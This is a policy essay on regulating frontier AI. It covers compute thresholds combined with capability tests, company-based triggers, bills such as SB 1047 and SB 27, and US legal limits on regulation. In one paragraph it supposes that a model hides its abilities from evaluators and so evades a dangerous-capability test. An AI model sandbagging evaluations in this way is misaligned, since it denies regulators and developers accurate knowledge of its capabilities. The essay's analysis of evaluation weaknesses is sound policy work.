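A second check can remove most of a threshold's false alarms. In the 200-run example, the threshold flags 8 of the 10 dangerous runs and 32 harmless ones. Suppose developers must then test those 40 models for dangerous abilities, and the test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. About 7 dangerous and 3 harmless models remain flagged. The share of flagged models that are dangerous rises from 20% to 69%, while the share of dangerous models caught falls from 80% to 72%.

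| Rule | Tests needed | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models caught | Share of caught models that are dangerous | Share of dangerous models caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold alone | 0 | 8 | 32 | 20% | 80% |
| Test every model | 200 | 9 | 19 | 32% | 90% |
| Threshold, then test | 40 | 7.2 | 3.2 | 69% | 72% |
| Lower threshold, then test | 89 | 8.1 | 8 | 50% | 81% |
| Threshold or test | 160 | 9.8 | 47.8 | 17% | 98% |

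The fourth row assumes that a lower threshold would flag 9 dangerous runs and 80 harmless ones. With the test added, the lower threshold catches slightly more of the dangerous models than the original threshold did alone, and a quarter as many harmless ones. A legislator who can rely on a good test can therefore lower the threshold without catching more harmless models.

The second stage also makes strict measures cheaper. In the example, blocking a harmless run costs society $50 million, so banning all 40 runs costs $200 million for every dangerous run stopped. If the government instead blocks only the models that fail the test, and each test costs $1 million, the cost falls to about $28 million per dangerous run stopped.

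California's SB 1047 combined a compute threshold with a second test, using "or" in one version and "and" in a later one. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP or likely to perform as well as models trained with that much compute in 2024. This was meant to keep dangerous models covered as algorithms improved. The final version covered only models that were trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train, so that harmless models would be exempt as chips became cheaper. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

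All these figures depend on how accurate the test is. If a model hides its abilities from evaluators, or a user later finds a way to unlock them, the test might flag only half of the dangerous models. The combined rule would then catch 4 of the 10. Officials might not notice, because dangerous models would still make up 56% of those caught. Developers can also test partly trained versions, but a government that fears the training run itself has to act on compute or on the company.

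Heim and Koessler argue that compute thresholds and capability thresholds serve different purposes, so debating which is better is misguided. A law that applied only to models known to be dangerous would give developers a reason not to test for danger. A compute threshold avoids this by requiring tests before anyone knows the results.

### Rules for companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose replacing the compute trigger with one based on the company. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research into broadly capable AI in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier.

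Ball and Ramakrishnan think compute thresholds will become harder to apply. A regulator has to decide whether to count the compute used to generate training data and the compute used to repeat a run that failed halfway. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, its training never ends. Companies could exploit each of these questions to stay below the threshold, and states could answer them differently. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and programming. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below 10^26 FLOP.

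Some dangers do not come from any single model. A developer could let a spy steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. A strong AI agent with no knowledge of pathogens could work with a weaker model that has that knowledge. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier developers with banks, which American law regulates largely as institutions because one bad decision can make a safe product risky overnight. Medicines change much less after they leave the factory, so regulators approve them one by one.

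Many Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, which strengthens the case for rules triggered by a developer's spending, because such rules would cover Anthropic however efficiently it trained its models. But like a general compute threshold, a spending trigger would miss a small laboratory with a dangerous biological model.

SB 27 uses a company trigger but weakens it. Lifland and colleagues point out that the $1 billion threshold counts only research on models above 10^25 FLOP, so a developer might avoid the law by doing more of its research with smaller models. They also worry that developers could pass research to start-ups the law doesn't cover and get the results back. Counting all frontier research, including work a developer pays others to do, would close most of these gaps. The company trigger can then determine who must test, and the test results can determine which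 models need stricter treatment.

### Limits in American law

A federal agency can regulate only if Congress has given it the power. Courts used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. *Legal Considerations* illustrates the difference with a 2011 case about energy standards for "small electric motors". Manufacturers argued that a motor of more than one horsepower was not small. The court found the law unclear and accepted the agency's limit of three horsepower. Today a court would be more likely to decide for itself what a term such as "small" or "frontier model" means.

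Two other doctrines apply to larger decisions. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in a 2022 case about power stations, an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. A national cap on research compute would surely qualify. The nondelegation doctrine requires Congress to give agencies an "intelligible principle" to follow. Courts have rarely enforced it strictly, and the Supreme Court declined to tighten it in 2025. Congress would be safest stating explicitly which agency may set a threshold, what that agency may measure and how often it may change the threshold. California courts apply similar state limits, and SB 27 may face a challenge because it lets an emergency office set the size of the cap.

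The Constitution also requires due process, which normally means notice and a fair hearing before the government takes someone's property, though there is an exception for emergencies. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close dangerous mines at once, because owners could get a prompt hearing afterwards. That precedent could help defend AB 1, which Newsweek reports would let California's Office of Emergency Services suspend a model's training, use or release. In 2015 the Court also limited inspections when it struck down a Los Angeles rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, with no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. A similar demand for a cloud company's customer records would probably fail too.

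Companies might also claim compensation. The government must pay when it takes property, and in 2015 the Supreme Court held that this applied to raisins that growers had to hand over to a national reserve. Seizing chips for a public reserve would therefore require payment. Limiting how a company uses its own chips probably would not, especially if the company could still use them to serve customers. The government may also owe compensation if it promises to keep a company's trade secrets and then reveals them, as the Court held in a 1984 case about pesticide data.

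States face a further limit because valid federal law overrides state law. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law against companies that did business with Burma because Congress had already set its own sanctions. A state probably could not ban chip sales to China, but for now it can regulate how companies develop AI.

Congress may remove that power. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft that would suspend state rules for three years. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the suspension covers state laws "targeting the development of AI models". The draft would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group said the draft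 did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft could block most of SB 53, AB 1 and SB 27 before anyone knew whether the federal duties worked. Three years is also a long time by the forecasts of SB 27's supporters, since Lifland and colleagues' median dates for an AI system that surpasses human AI researchers all fall in 2027.
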